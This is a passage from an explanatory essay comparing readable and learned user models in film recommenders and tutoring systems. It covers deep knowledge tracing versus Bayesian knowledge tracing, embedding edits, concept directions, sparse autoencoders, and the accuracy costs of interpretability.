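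It is less clear how much the hidden state captures about particular skills. *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing* reports that a right answer on one skill raised the forecasts for most of the others. When the researchers simulated a student who repeatedly answered questions on a single skill correctly, the network ended up in nearly the same state whichever of three skills they chose, and after 20 answers it forecast success on most skills. They conclude that DKT tracks something closer to general ability. When they left the recurrent part of the network at its random starting values and trained only the last layer, the AUC on one dataset fell only from 0.82 to 0.79. The network's success may therefore come more from a rich record of recent answers than from having learned how knowledge develops.

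### Editing the numbers

Suppose the user with the vector (2, 1) wants less horror. The horror film's vector is (1.0, 0.2), so its score depends mostly on the user's first number. Cutting that number from 2 to 0.5 reduces the horror film's score from 2.2 to 0.7. It also reduces the foreign drama's score from 1.5 to 0.15, because the drama's vector has a large first number too, and raises the comedy's score from 0.6 to 0.9. The user now gets comedies first and hardly any foreign drama.

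An engineer could instead solve for the scores the user wants, which are 0 for the horror film and an unchanged 1.5 for the foreign drama. These two equations have exactly one solution, (0.625, −3.125), but it gives the comedy a score of −3.25, although the user never complained about comedies.

More dimensions would help with this example. Suppose each film had a third number, equal to 1 for the horror film and 0 for the other two, and the user's third number started at 0. Changing it to −2.2 would bring the horror film's score to 0 and leave the other scores unchanged. In general, each extra dimension lets an editor set one more score exactly, as long as the film vectors are different enough.

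Real systems can have many dimensions. Rendle, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks*, got their best results on MovieLens data with 2,000 numbers per user, although users had only 73 ratings on average. An editor could in principle set the scores of 2,000 films exactly, but would first need to know what all 2,000 scores should be, and the scores of the remaining films in a catalogue of 27,000 would still change in ways nobody had chosen. If a system fits only the films a person has rated, countless vectors match 73 ratings equally well, and regularisation selects one of them.

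DKT's hidden state is harder still to edit. Changing one hidden value affects the forecast for every skill with a nonzero weight on it. It also affects how the network responds to the next answer, because the gates depend on the previous hidden state. *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) could estimate a student's knowledge of a skill only by averaging the network's forecasts over the questions on that skill, so there was no stored estimate for a teacher to change.

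### Correcting the data instead

Defenders of learned models can accept all this and reply that nobody needs to edit an embedding. The embedding is a summary of the data, so users should correct the data. A service can let people re-rate items, delete parts of their history, click "not interested", or start again.

Developers can also correct the data for everyone at once. Hu and colleagues noticed that households often left the television on the same channel for hours, perhaps while the viewer slept. They therefore gave less weight to programmes that followed without a change of channel, halving the weight of the third and reducing that of the fifth by 99%. This one rule dealt with a common mistake in hundreds of thousands of user models without any viewer having to find it. Developers could apply the same rule to a symbolic model built from the same viewing data, so this is an argument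 for good data cleaning in general. The rule would not correct for a guest who picks every film deliberately.

If the guest's ratings are the problem, deleting them is close to ideal, because the remaining ratings all belong to the owner. Deleting ratings is much less effective when the data are right and the inference is wrong. The table shows what happens to the user whose vector is (2, 1), with *k* = 0 throughout. In the last row, the user has rated 100 films of each kind instead of one.

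| Correction | New vector | Horror | Foreign drama | Comedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2.20 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| Re-rate the horror film as 0 | (0.71, 0.30) | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Delete the horror rating | (2, 1) | 2.20 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| Re-rate one horror film out of 100 as 0 | (1.99, 0.99) | 2.19 | 1.49 | 0.60 |

Re-rating the horror film lowers its score, but also removes most of the foreign drama's score. The model describes each person with only two numbers, and no pair of numbers fits someone who likes that drama and is indifferent to horror without a large error about comedy, so the result is a compromise. Deleting the rating has no effect, because the ratings for the drama and the comedy are enough to determine the vector, and that vector implies a taste for horror. Defenders of the model value its ability to fill gaps from other people's data, but here that ability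 restores the mistake.

The last row shows why a single signal among hundreds has so little effect. When a user has 100 times as many ratings of the same kinds of films, *V*′*V* is 100 times as large, and changing one rating moves the vector a hundredth as much. Someone with a long history would have to re-rate dozens of films to see a difference. This dilution is weaker in models with many dimensions, because a film may have features that few of the user's other films share, and changing its rating then moves the vector more.

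Explanations can help people decide what to delete. Hu and colleagues showed how to rewrite each score as a sum of contributions from everything the household had watched. For one household, *Batman: The Series* and *Superman: The Series* were among the top reasons for recommending *Spider-Man*. But for the three recommendations they looked at, the five most important programmes accounted for only 35 to 40% of the score. A viewer who deleted all five would probably still get much the same recommendation, and the model would lose accurate information about what they had watched.

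Another limitation of deletion, in models based on viewing alone, is that it doesn't record a dislike. Deleting a horror film from the history puts it in the same category as thousands of programmes the viewer has never heard of. Hu and colleagues' basic formula gives a programme watched once in full a preference of 1 and a weight of 41, and an unwatched programme a preference of 0 and a weight of 1. *Fast Matrix Factorization for Online Recommendation with Implicit Feedback* (2017) describes a similar treatment of missing entries as usual practice.

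A developer could store a click on a "not interested" button as a preference of 0 with a high weight, so that one click counts for as much as dozens of ordinary signals. But the click may mean that the user dislikes horror, dislikes this film, or saw it last week, and a heavy weight on the wrong reading would badly distort the user's vector. Outsiders would have to test a system to find out whether the company gives such clicks much weight.

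A reset removes everything the system had got right along with its mistakes. The service then has too little data to infer much about the person, which researchers call the cold-start problem. The problem may not last long. Hu and colleagues found that their forecasts were much worse for households with almost no viewing history, but about equally good for the rest. They suspect that heavy viewing often meant several people were sharing a television, which would have hidden the benefit of a longer history.

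Correcting a tutor's data is more awkward, because the student did give the recorded answers. A teacher who knows a student has mastered fractions could add invented right answers to the record. DKT would then also raise its forecasts for many skills the teacher had said nothing about, judging by the simulated student who always answered correctly.

### Steering along named directions

Some researchers have tried to let users correct the embedding itself in ordinary words. The user responds to a particular recommendation with a request, called a critique, for something "less violent", and the system calculates which combination of numbers to change.

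Göpfert and colleagues find these combinations with concept activation vectors. They first train an ordinary recommender on ratings alone. For a tag such as "violent", they then collect films that people have given that tag and films that the same people have given only other tags, and fit a direction that separates the two groups. The further a film lies in that direction, the more violent it should be. Their best method for linear directions put an average of about 80% of film pairs in the right order across the 164 most used tags, and about 91% for "sci-fi".

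As a check, they added a tag for films released in odd-numbered years, which presumably has nothing to do with taste. Accuracy for this tag was around 50%, no better than guessing. So the embedding seems to contain the concepts that help predict ratings and omit those that don't. That suits recommendation, but a user can't adjust their recommendations using a concept that matters to them and to few other people.

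Naming a direction makes an edit easier to request, but the edit can still have side effects. In the two-number example, the direction (1, 1) gives the horror film a value of 1.2, the foreign drama 0.6 and the comedy 0.8. Moving the user backwards along it until the horror film scores 0 gives a vector of about (0.17, −0.83). The foreign drama's score then falls from 1.5 to 0.4 and the comedy's from 0.6 to −0.87. Göpfert and colleagues also point out that a straight direction can represent only people who want as much violence as possible or as little as possible, not someone who likes a moderate amount. They therefore also look for concepts in the hidden layers of a neural network, where the relation to preferences can be curved, and this raised accuracy slightly.

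Loepp and colleagues build the tags into matrix factorisation from the start. Their system learns how each tag relates to the latent factors, so it can describe any user's vector in tags, even if that user has never tagged a film. It then adds the tag weights that the user sets with sliders to this description. In their prototype the weights ran from 0 to 1, so users could ask for more black humour but not for less horror.

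Since 2025, researchers have adapted the sparse autoencoder, a tool from work on large language models. It converts an embedding into a much longer list in which only a few entries are above zero, then reconstructs the embedding from that list. Researchers hope that each entry will stand for one recognisable concept. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) reports that, in models that predict a user's next item, changing such entries altered the output in ways that matched the entries' apparent meanings.

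Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, did this for recommenders that compress a user's whole history into one embedding. In one set-up, they expanded an embedding of 1,024 numbers into 8,192 possible "knobs", of which at most 16 could be active for any user. They used viewers' tags only afterwards, to label the knobs. The clearest matches were with tags for directors and franchises, such as Quentin Tarantino and James Bond, and the vaguest were with tags such as "boring".

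To steer the recommendations, they scale the active entries so that they add up to 1, shrink all of them by a fraction α, and add α to the chosen entry. If a user's entries are 0.5 for horror, 0.3 for drama and 0.2 for comedy, boosting comedy with α = 0.15 gives 0.425, 0.255 and 0.32. For one fan of classic Hollywood films and musicals, boosting the "love story" entry by the same amount added *Titanic*, but also *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music*, so the recommendations still reflected the person's existing tastes.

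In the best case, the conversion reduced accuracy only slightly. With 32 active entries, a recommender called ELSA kept 97% of its original NDCG over the top 20 films. A second recommender, MultVAE, was much harder to convert. Many of its tags shared the same most representative knob, and boosting those knobs did not steer the recommendations.

Spišák and colleagues tested boosting on recorded data, without live users, and call the extension to turning a knob down trivial. The operation is easy, since the system only has to set an entry to zero, but its effect isn't limited to that entry. The recommender converts the list back into an ordinary embedding before it scores any films, so removing the horror entry lowers the score of every film whose vector overlaps with that entry's direction. The system also recomputes the list from the person's viewing history, so a service would have to store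 corrections separately, as CLEAR does.

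## Whether a readable model must be less accurate: the argument and the evidence from tutoring

When Spišák and colleagues converted ELSA's embeddings into 32 active knobs per user, the recommender lost 3% of its NDCG. Information theory gives reason to expect some loss whenever a system replaces a person's full record with a summary. This argument is sound, but it supports weaker conclusions about readable user models than it seems to, and tutoring researchers have spent more than ten years measuring the loss in practice.

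### What a summary can lose

Suppose a system records a person's history and computes a summary from it, such as a list of mastery estimates. Any forecast that uses only the summary, such as a prediction of the person's next answer, can also be made from the history, because the summary can be computed from it. The best forecast from the summary therefore can't be more accurate than the best forecast from the history.

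Log loss puts a number on the difference. The log loss of a forecast is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what then happened, so an event forecast at 50% costs 1 bit and an event forecast at 90% costs 0.15. Write *L*(*Z*) for the lowest average log loss that any forecast from *Z* can reach, and *L*(*H*) for the same quantity with the full history. Then

*L*(*Z*) − *L*(*H*) = *I*(*Y*; *H* | *Z*)

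The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, the information about the outcome that the history holds beyond the summary. It is never negative.

Suppose a summary records only that a student got two of the last four exercises right. Half of these students got the first two right, and the other half got the last two right. If the students who got the last two right get the next exercise right 90% of the time and the others 50%, a system that knows the order of the answers can reach an average log loss of 0.73 bits. With only the summary, the best a system can do is forecast 70% for everyone, which gives an average log loss of 0.88 bits, or 0.15 bits more.

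This argument applies whether or not people can read *Z*. DKT's hidden state is also a summary of the student's answers, and an embedding can likewise summarize a viewer's ratings. A readable summary need not lose information that would help prediction. If BKT's assumptions were true and its parameters were right, its probability of mastery would contain everything in the student's answers that helps predict how they will do on the next exercise in that skill. Khajah and colleagues point out that the only way to check such assumptions is to build a model without them and see whether it predicts better.

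A readable model can also be more accurate for two reasons that the inequality doesn't rule out. The first is that developers have to approximate the best forecast from *H* using limited data. A flexible model can overfit, which means it fits accidents of the training data that don't recur. DKT has more than a thousand times as many parameters as BKT, and with few students the extra estimation error may exceed the 0.15 bits that the summary lost.

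A correction can also add information that was never in *H*. Suppose a teacher has watched these students work on paper and can divide them into a group that will get the next exercise right 95% of the time and a group that will do so 45% of the time. The summary and the teacher's judgement together make possible a log loss of 0.64 bits, lower than the 0.73 bits possible with the full history. In general, a corrected summary *Z* predicts better than an uncorrected history when the correction *C* adds more information than the summary lost (*I*(*Y*; *C* | *Z*) > *I*(*Y*; *H* | *Z*)). The advantage lasts only while the learned model cannot use the correction, because a system with both *H* and *C* could in principle do at least as well as one with *Z* and *C*.

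### Many models with similar accuracy

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability is often a myth. For a finite dataset, there are usually a great many models that predict almost equally well. These models can differ widely in form, so if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple enough to read. Rudin's best-known example is a set of three short rules about age, sex and past offences, which predicted rearrest in Florida about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score.

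The argument gives developers a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee they will find one. Rudin makes the claim mainly for structured data whose features already mean something, such as a count of past offences, and less for raw data such as image pixels. Tutoring data fits the first description fairly well. Khajah and colleagues make a similar distinction, and note that exercises, skills and answers have some psychological meaning before any model processes them.

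Data from a thousand students may not be enough to separate two models whose AUC differs by 0.01, but data from a million will be. If readable models do well only because the datasets are too small to reveal a difference, they should fall behind as datasets grow.

Readable models can also take more work to build. Building DKT didn't require an analysis of how students learn, whereas Khajah and colleagues needed expertise in the subject and a separate remedy for each of BKT's limitations. Rudin accepts this but thinks the work is worthwhile when decisions have serious consequences. That is easier to accept for a school than for a film service, whose mistakes do little harm.

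### The lead claimed for deep knowledge tracing

In *Deep Knowledge Tracing*, Piech, Bassen and colleagues (2015) introduced DKT and reported a much higher AUC for it than for BKT on every dataset they tried. The 2009–10 data from ASSISTments, an online mathematics tutor for schools, became the field's standard benchmark.

| Dataset | Students | Answers | BKT | DKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated students | 4,000 | 200,000 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
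| Khan Academy, eighth-grade mathematics | 47,495 | 1.4 million | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| ASSISTments 2009–10 | 15,931 | 526,000 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

The new method seemed to improve on the best earlier ASSISTments score, 0.69, by 25%. On the Khan Academy data, BKT did only a little better than a baseline that scored 0.63 by predicting each exercise's average success rate for every student.

Problems with the ASSISTments result emerged within a year. Gervet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?*, credit Xiong and colleagues (2016) with showing that the ASSISTments file contained duplicate rows and that DKT's creators had misunderstood its format. Nobody outside the original team could check the Khan Academy result; Khajah and colleagues asked for the data but did not get permission to use them.

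*Back to the Basics* explains that when a question involved two skills, the file held two rows for the same answer. DKT processes a student's rows in order, so it received the answer in one row before predicting it in the next. About a quarter of the rows were duplicates of this kind. BKT normally gets no such help, because developers put each skill's rows in a separate sequence. The researchers could reproduce the score of 0.86 with the duplicates left in, but DKT's advantage disappeared when the duplicates were removed.

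The two models' scores also seem to have been calculated differently. Khajah and colleagues found that the code for DKT pooled all predictions before computing the AUC, while the earlier BKT result of 0.69 was an average of separate AUCs for each skill. These two methods can give very different scores. Suppose students get nine out of ten exercises right on an easy skill and three out of ten on a hard one, and a model forecasts 0.9 for every easy exercise and 0.3 for every hard one. Within each skill, every exercise has the same forecast, so the AUC is 0.5. Pooled over both skills, the AUC is 0.81, because the model ranks easy exercises above hard ones. With pooled scoring, Khajah and colleagues obtained 0.73 for ordinary BKT on ASSISTments instead of 0.67. By their calculation, this increase accounts for nearly a third of the reported gap between the models.

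*Back to the Basics* compared DKT with item response theory (IRT), a method from the 1950s. In its simplest form, IRT gives each student one number for ability and each question one number for difficulty, and calculates the chance of a right answer from the difference between them. IRT models matched or beat DKT on data from ASSISTments, an algebra tutor and Knewton, the education company where most of the researchers worked. A version of IRT that grouped similar questions did best overall.

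The test put DKT at a disadvantage on the two larger datasets, because the researchers didn't have the computing power to train it on individual questions and had to give it broader labels than the IRT models used. A single number for ability is very easy to read and change, though a teacher can't use it to record that a student understands fractions but not ratios.

### Adding what BKT leaves out

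Khajah and colleagues suspected that DKT could use four patterns in students' answers that BKT could not: recent answers are more informative than old ones, the order of exercises on different skills matters, some skills resemble each other, and some students are better than others at everything. On ASSISTments, a student's accuracy on the first few skills had a correlation of 0.39 with accuracy on the next one, but BKT can't use this correlation when it models each skill separately.

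They then extended BKT in three ways drawn from earlier research, some of it their own. The first allows for students forgetting a skill. The second estimates each student's general ability and uses it to adjust the chances of slipping and guessing. The third, called skill discovery, regroups the exercises into new skills when that makes BKT fit students' progress better.

| Dataset | Ordinary BKT | BKT with all three extensions | DKT |
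|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009–10 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Simulated students | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Engineering statics | – | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Spanish exercises | – | 0.85 | 0.84 |

On average, the extended BKT predicted as well as DKT. The comparison on ASSISTments may favor DKT, since its 0.86 is the original figure, from data that contained duplicates. When Gervet and colleagues repeated the test on cleaned data, the extended BKT and DKT both scored about 0.76.

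Whether the extended model is still readable depends on the extension. A forgetting rate and an ability estimate each have a clear meaning. Skill discovery, however, produces unnamed groups of exercises, and *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* argues that this gives BKT the same problem as learned models, because the skills no longer match human-defined ones. This hardly matters on ASSISTments, where forgetting alone raised the AUC to 0.83 and the other extensions added nothing further. On the simulated data, where the models had no skill labels, skill discovery produced most of the gain.

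Forgetting also makes a teacher's corrections less permanent. In ordinary BKT, a probability of mastery set to 1 stays at 1. With a forgetting rate of 5% per exercise, it falls to 0.95 at the next step, and later answers can change it again. Khajah and colleagues also count exercises on other skills as chances to forget. If a student does nine exercises on other topics before returning to fractions, the chance of having forgotten fractions is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. A teacher's estimate of 0.95 would then have dropped to 0.57 without the student answering any questions on fractions. The extension that improved accuracy most on ASSISTments can therefore make corrections fade sooner.

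*On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing* gives more evidence that recent answers explain much of DKT's success. Ding and Larson kept each student's answers within a skill in their original order but spread them among answers on other skills. This reordering doesn't affect BKT. On one version of the ASSISTments data, DKT's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.72, slightly below the 0.73 of performance factors analysis (PFA), a simple model that counts a student's right and wrong answers on each skill. The fall was smaller on other datasets, between 0.02 and 0.04 on four of them.

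A student who has just made three mistakes in a row may be tired or distracted, which makes the next answer more likely to be wrong whatever skill it tests. DKT can use this pattern to improve its predictions. But tiredness and distraction are separate from knowledge of fractions, so a teacher who corrects the estimate of that knowledge isn't disputing their effect on the next answer.

### When the learned model wins

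The early studies used different datasets and compared DKT with different methods, so they couldn't show which approach was best overall. Gervet and colleagues compared the main methods on nine datasets. DKT's closest rival was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The features were the question's difficulty, the easiness of the skills involved, and the numbers of right and wrong answers the student had given so far, both in total and on those skills. The model takes the logarithm of one plus each count, so going from no right answers to three has as much effect as going from three to fifteen.

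| Dataset | Students per question (median) | Answers per student (median) | Logistic regression | DKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra 2005–06 | 1 | 581 | 0.831 | 0.821 |
| Bridge to Algebra 2006–07 | 4 | 1,373 | 0.803 | 0.790 |
| ASSISTments 2009–10 | 10 | 32 | 0.772 | 0.757 |
| ASSISTments 2012–13 | 22 | 59 | 0.751 | 0.771 |
| ASSISTments 2017 | 90 | 489 | 0.714 | 0.770 |
| Engineering statics | 136 | 635 | 0.819 | 0.829 |
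| Squirrel AI mathematics | 137 | 154 | 0.765 | 0.772 |
| Spanish exercises | 178 | 2,924 | 0.863 | 0.832 |
| ASSISTments 2015 | – | 31 | 0.702 | 0.731 |

Logistic regression won on four datasets and DKT on five, but DKT's average lead over all nine was only 0.006. This roughly fits the reply to Rudin, since the simpler model won where few students had tried each question and DKT won on most of the rest. Gervet and colleagues checked this by training both models on samples of different sizes from the Squirrel AI data. Logistic regression was ahead with fewer than a million answers and DKT with more. Even with all six million answers, DKT led by only 0.007, so choosing the readable model would lose little accuracy.

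The largest gap, 0.056 on ASSISTments 2017, comes mostly from students' repeated attempts at the same question, which the logistic regression wasn't designed for. When the researchers kept only first attempts, the gap shrank to 0.016. They also trained separate DKT models for each skill, so that none could use answers on other skills, and these still beat logistic regression on this dataset (0.744 against 0.714) and on engineering statics (0.827 against 0.819). In both datasets, students work through the material in a fixed order, and DKT can use the exact sequence of answers, while the regression has only counts.

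On the Spanish exercises, by contrast, DKT stopped improving after about 1,000 answers from a student, while logistic regression kept improving. This is probably because DKT's learned hidden state loses information about much earlier answers, which logistic regression's counts still include.

DKT has an advantage with new students. On the Squirrel AI data, it came close to its best performance after 10 answers, while logistic regression needed 60. That could be reason enough to choose DKT for a tutor that students use for only an hour or two.

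Gervet and colleagues left ordinary BKT out of their runs because published results already showed it was far less accurate. That matters for correctability because BKT's state is easier to correct than the regression's. In the regression, a teacher can read that a student has 4 right and 11 wrong answers on fractions, but no entry stands for mastery. To record that the student has since mastered fractions, the teacher would have to invent some right answers or discount the wrong ones.

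The named skills also contributed little to prediction. On seven of the nine datasets, adding the experts' skill labels to the logistic regression raised its AUC by 0.01 or less. Gervet and colleagues take this as a sign that many of the labels are poor. A developer who cared only about accuracy could often leave the labels out, but the model would then contain no estimate of a student's skill at fractions for a teacher to read.

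Gervet and colleagues think developers needn't choose between accuracy and readability. They recommend one model for selecting exercises, which can be a black box if that is more accurate, and a separate readable model for improving the course material. This makes sense for course designers, who want to know which skills are badly taught, but it works less well for correction. If a tutor shows mastery bars from a readable model but selects exercises with DKT, a teacher who changes a bar won't change the exercises. Gervet and colleagues themselves say that a model students can inspect has to be both accurate and interpretable.

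### Readable features against attention

Around 2019, researchers began to replace DKT's recurrent network with attention, which weights each past answer by its relevance to the current question. Some of the reported results were again hard to reproduce. One attention model had a published AUC of 0.85 on ASSISTments 2015, but Gervet and colleagues got 0.73 for it, no better than DKT. Other models had the same problem. *Deep Knowledge Tracing and Dynamic Student Classification for Knowledge Tracing* (2018) reported 0.92 on ASSISTments 2009–10 for a version of DKT that also sorts students into ability groups. Three years later, a paper with the same lead author reported 0.735 for the same model.

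The later paper, *Interpretable Knowledge Tracing* (Minn, Vie and colleagues, 2021), mainly presents a readable model called IKT. IKT uses BKT's estimate of mastery for the current skill, a group number for the student's general ability, and the question's difficulty on a ten-point scale. A small Bayesian network combines these through probability tables, so a teacher can see whether a forecast of failure comes from weak mastery or a hard question. *Enhanced Interpretable Knowledge Tracing for Students' Performance Prediction with Human-understandable Feature Space* (Minn and Nkambou, 2025) replaces the group number with two success rates, one for the current skill and one for questions of similar difficulty. The table gives AUC from the two papers, with AKT-R as the attention model.

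| Model | Uses question difficulty | ASSISTments 2009–10 | ASSISTments 2012–13 | Algebra 2005–06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BKT | No | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| DKT | No | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| IRT | Yes | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| AKT-R | Yes | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| IKT without difficulty | No | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| IKT | Yes | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 2025 version | Yes | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The readable models in the table beat DKT easily, but nearly all of IKT's lead comes from question difficulty, which DKT didn't have. Without question difficulty, IKT is about level with DKT on the first two datasets and well behind on the third. AKT-R did have that information, and the readable models do clearly better than it on one dataset, slightly worse on another and about equally well on the third. BKT's scores are lower than they need be because Minn and colleagues averaged them over skills, a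 practice Khajah and colleagues had criticised five years earlier.

Even IKT's win over AKT-R may be partly an artefact. Minn and colleagues define a question's difficulty by the share of students in the dataset who got it right at the first attempt, and don't say that they excluded the students used for testing. If they included them, each test answer helped determine the difficulty value used to predict it. With only five students to a question, one answer makes up a fifth of that share.

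Question difficulty is a property of the question, not the student, so a system could estimate it with a method nobody can read and still keep a short, readable model of each student. Much of the accuracy difference in these comparisons therefore doesn't depend on whether the user model is symbolic or learned.

The 2025 paper is weaker evidence about current learned models than its date suggests. Its AUC figures for the older models are identical to those from 2021, so the researchers presumably reused them, and AKT-R dates from 2020. The comparison includes no tracer built on a large language model. It supports the claim that a readable model can be about as accurate as a good neural network from 2020, on three datasets that the field has worked on for years.

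Since 2016, readable models that use more information than ordinary BKT have mostly scored within a few hundredths of learned models, and sometimes ahead of them. *Representation Learning of Auxiliary Concepts for Improved Student Modeling and Exercise Recommendation* (2025) still describes DKT as typically more accurate than BKT but less transparent, a common belief that is true of ordinary BKT.

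### The next answer and the later test

All these scores measure how well a model predicts a student's next answer inside the tutoring program. Teachers usually care more about what students can do afterwards. *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* notes that researchers now most often judge a model's estimate of knowledge by how well it predicts performance, although the estimate itself is supposed to be the goal.

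Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Modifying Deep Knowledge Tracing for Multi-step Problems*, report that DKT predicts recorded answers accurately but often gives inconsistent estimates for individual skills when a tutor uses it live. This inconsistency is a serious fault in a program that has to decide when a student is ready to move on.

*Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* compared the models' skill estimates with scores on a later test. Its data came from 598 sixth-graders who worked through 36 or 48 problems on decimals and then took a 43-question test on the same four skills. Scruggs, Baker and McLaren calculated the correlation between each model's estimate for a skill and the student's test score on it.

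For DKT, they used its average prediction over the questions the student had attempted on that skill. For BKT and PFA, they tried both the usual estimate at the end of practice and the same kind of average. They included DKVMN, a neural network with a separate memory for skills it finds itself.

| Estimate | Ordering decimals | Number line | Completing sequences | Adding decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
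| DKT, average | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| DKVMN, average | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| PFA, final | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| PFA, average | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| BKT, final | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| BKT, average | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

The neural networks look far better than the usual estimates from BKT and PFA on most of the skills. But averaging brings PFA level with DKT on all four, and only DKVMN on adding decimals is clearly ahead of PFA's average. Using an average instead of a final estimate made more difference than using a neural network instead of a simple model. *Module 4*, a set of teaching slides on DKT, describes a similar result from 2023, in which estimates built from the correctness forecasts of BKT and of a rating method called Elo beat those methods' own estimates of skill.

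A plausible explanation is that this program made students retry each problem until they got it right. By the end, a model may rate nearly everyone highly, while the average still shows who struggled along the way. The average would then be little more than a smoothed success rate. The study doesn't include the plain share of right answers in its comparison, so it doesn't show how much the models add. It is also a single study of one topic in five schools.

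The result complicates the case for correction, though. A teacher can overrule BKT's final estimate, and the tutor then uses the corrected number for its next forecast. On three of the four skills, however, an average of past forecasts predicted the test at least as well as the final estimate, and overruling that average would not change any future forecast. A developer could store the teacher's correction next to the average, but would have to decide how to combine the two.

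Other data may predict performance on a later test better than right and wrong answers do. *Predicting Students' Future Success* describes a model that combines IRT with a neural network trained on students' clicks. The model came second on the public leaderboard and third on the private one in a 2023 competition to predict answers on a test after practice. Its forecast depends only partly on the readable IRT estimate of the student's ability, because the network also contributes.

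Better forecasts also don't guarantee better teaching. Gervet and colleagues cite Rollinson and Brunskill (2015), who showed that models with similar accuracy can lead a tutor to make very different recommendations. Gervet and colleagues suspect that the weakest parts of today's tutors are the rules for choosing exercises and the definitions of skills, and that the forecasts are already good enough by comparison. If they are right, students would notice little loss if a developer gave up 0.01 of AUC for a model that teachers can correct.

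## How much accuracy recommenders lose when the user model is readable

Unlike a mathematics tutor, which can take its vocabulary from the syllabus, a film recommender has no ready-made list of what people like in films. Balog and colleagues asked how much accuracy a recommender would have to lose to let users read and change what it uses about them. They averaged each person's ratings into tag weights, then added a way to qualify a tag, a way to keep the list of tags short, and a term for what everyone else thinks of a film.

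### Five statements about a viewer

A single tag is often too crude to describe a preference, since someone may dislike science fiction in general but enjoy it when it is about space exploration. Balog and colleagues give some pairs of tags their own weight, equal to the mean rating for films with both tags minus the weight of the first tag. If the person's ratings average −0.4 for science fiction and 0.5 for science fiction about space, the pair's weight is 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9. The system can then generate a sentence saying that the user doesn't like science fiction unless it is about space exploration.

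With more than 5,000 tags and many more pairs, the system has to choose which statements to show. It drops tags whose mean rating isn't significantly different from zero and scores the single tags that remain by a simple formula, which it extends to pairs:

utility = coverage × significance × size of the weight

Coverage is the share of the person's rated films that have the tag or the share that don't, whichever is smaller. Significance is the size of the weight divided by its standard error, capped at 2. Suppose someone has rated 40 films, and the 10 horror films among them have a mean of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error is 0.6/√10 = 0.19, so significance is capped at 2 and the utility is 0.25 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.30. A "drama" tag on 36 of the 40 films, with a mean of 0.3, gets only 0.1 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.06, because a tag on nearly every film barely distinguishes them. The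 system picks the statement with the highest utility, recalculates coverage using only the films that no chosen statement covers, and repeats until it has five statements.

To rank films, the system combines these statements with popularity. Leaving out terms that are the same for every film, a film's score is

ln(*n*₊ + 1) − ln(*N* + 1 − *n*₋) + the sum of *w* × ln(1 + 1/(*μf*))

Of the *N* users in the training data, *n*₊ liked the film and *n*₋ disliked it. The sum runs over the chosen tags and pairs that apply to the film, where *w* is the weight of each tag or pair, *f* is the share of all films that have it, and *μ* is a constant that the developer sets. Rare tags therefore count for more than common ones.

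Popularity can outweigh even a strong dislike. Suppose 5% of films have the horror tag and *μ* is 1. Setting the weight for horror to −1 lowers a horror film's score by ln 21, or about 3.0. But a film that 40,000 people liked starts about 4.6 ahead of one that 400 liked, so a famous horror film would still rank above an obscure comedy. A smaller *μ* would give the user's statements more influence.

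### Two tests that disagree

Balog and colleagues first tested the model on MovieLens-20M, a public set of film ratings. They hid a fifth of the ratings of 1,000 users and had each method rank the films that each user had not visibly rated. The readable model, which here used all its statements rather than just five, plus the popularity term, reached an NDCG of 0.228. The best learned method, BPR-SLIM, which learns how strongly liking one film predicts liking another, reached 0.359. Recommending the most popular films to everyone scored 0.214, so the readable model achieved about a tenth of BPR-SLIM's improvement over popularity. The learned methods ran on default settings, so tuning might have put them further ahead.

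The second test gave a very different result. In it, 122 people recruited through a crowdsourcing platform each rated 20 to 80 films and later judged 20 possible recommendations.

| Method | NDCG, top 5 | NDCG, top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity alone | 0.721 | 0.628 |
| BPR-SLIM | 0.624 | 0.511 |
| Five statements | 0.543 | 0.499 |
| Five statements and popularity | 0.748 | 0.643 |
| All statements | 0.663 | 0.648 |
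| All statements and popularity | 0.782 | 0.670 |

One reason for the disagreement is that the first test treated every film a user hadn't rated as a bad recommendation. Unrated films made up 77% of BPR-SLIM's top tens and 85% of the readable model's. A method can do well under this rule by predicting which films people have already watched. Learned methods are good at that, but it does little for a viewer looking for something new. Sanner, Balog and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* that people had already seen 46% of the films recommended by a learned method called EASE, compared with 22% of films drawn at random from the 1,000 most popular.

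The second test had its own bias, in favour of the readable model. To choose the 20 films, the researchers started with the top-five lists of BPR-SLIM, another learned method and the readable model, then filled the remaining places with films recommended by variants of the readable model. As a result, up to 39% of the films in some methods' top tens were unjudged, compared with less than 25% in the readable model's. The top-five scores are fairer, because people had judged almost all of those films. The learned methods also had only a few dozen ratings per person, fewer than MovieLens users often have. Success on recorded data also failed to carry over to people's judgements in the survey by Sun and colleagues.

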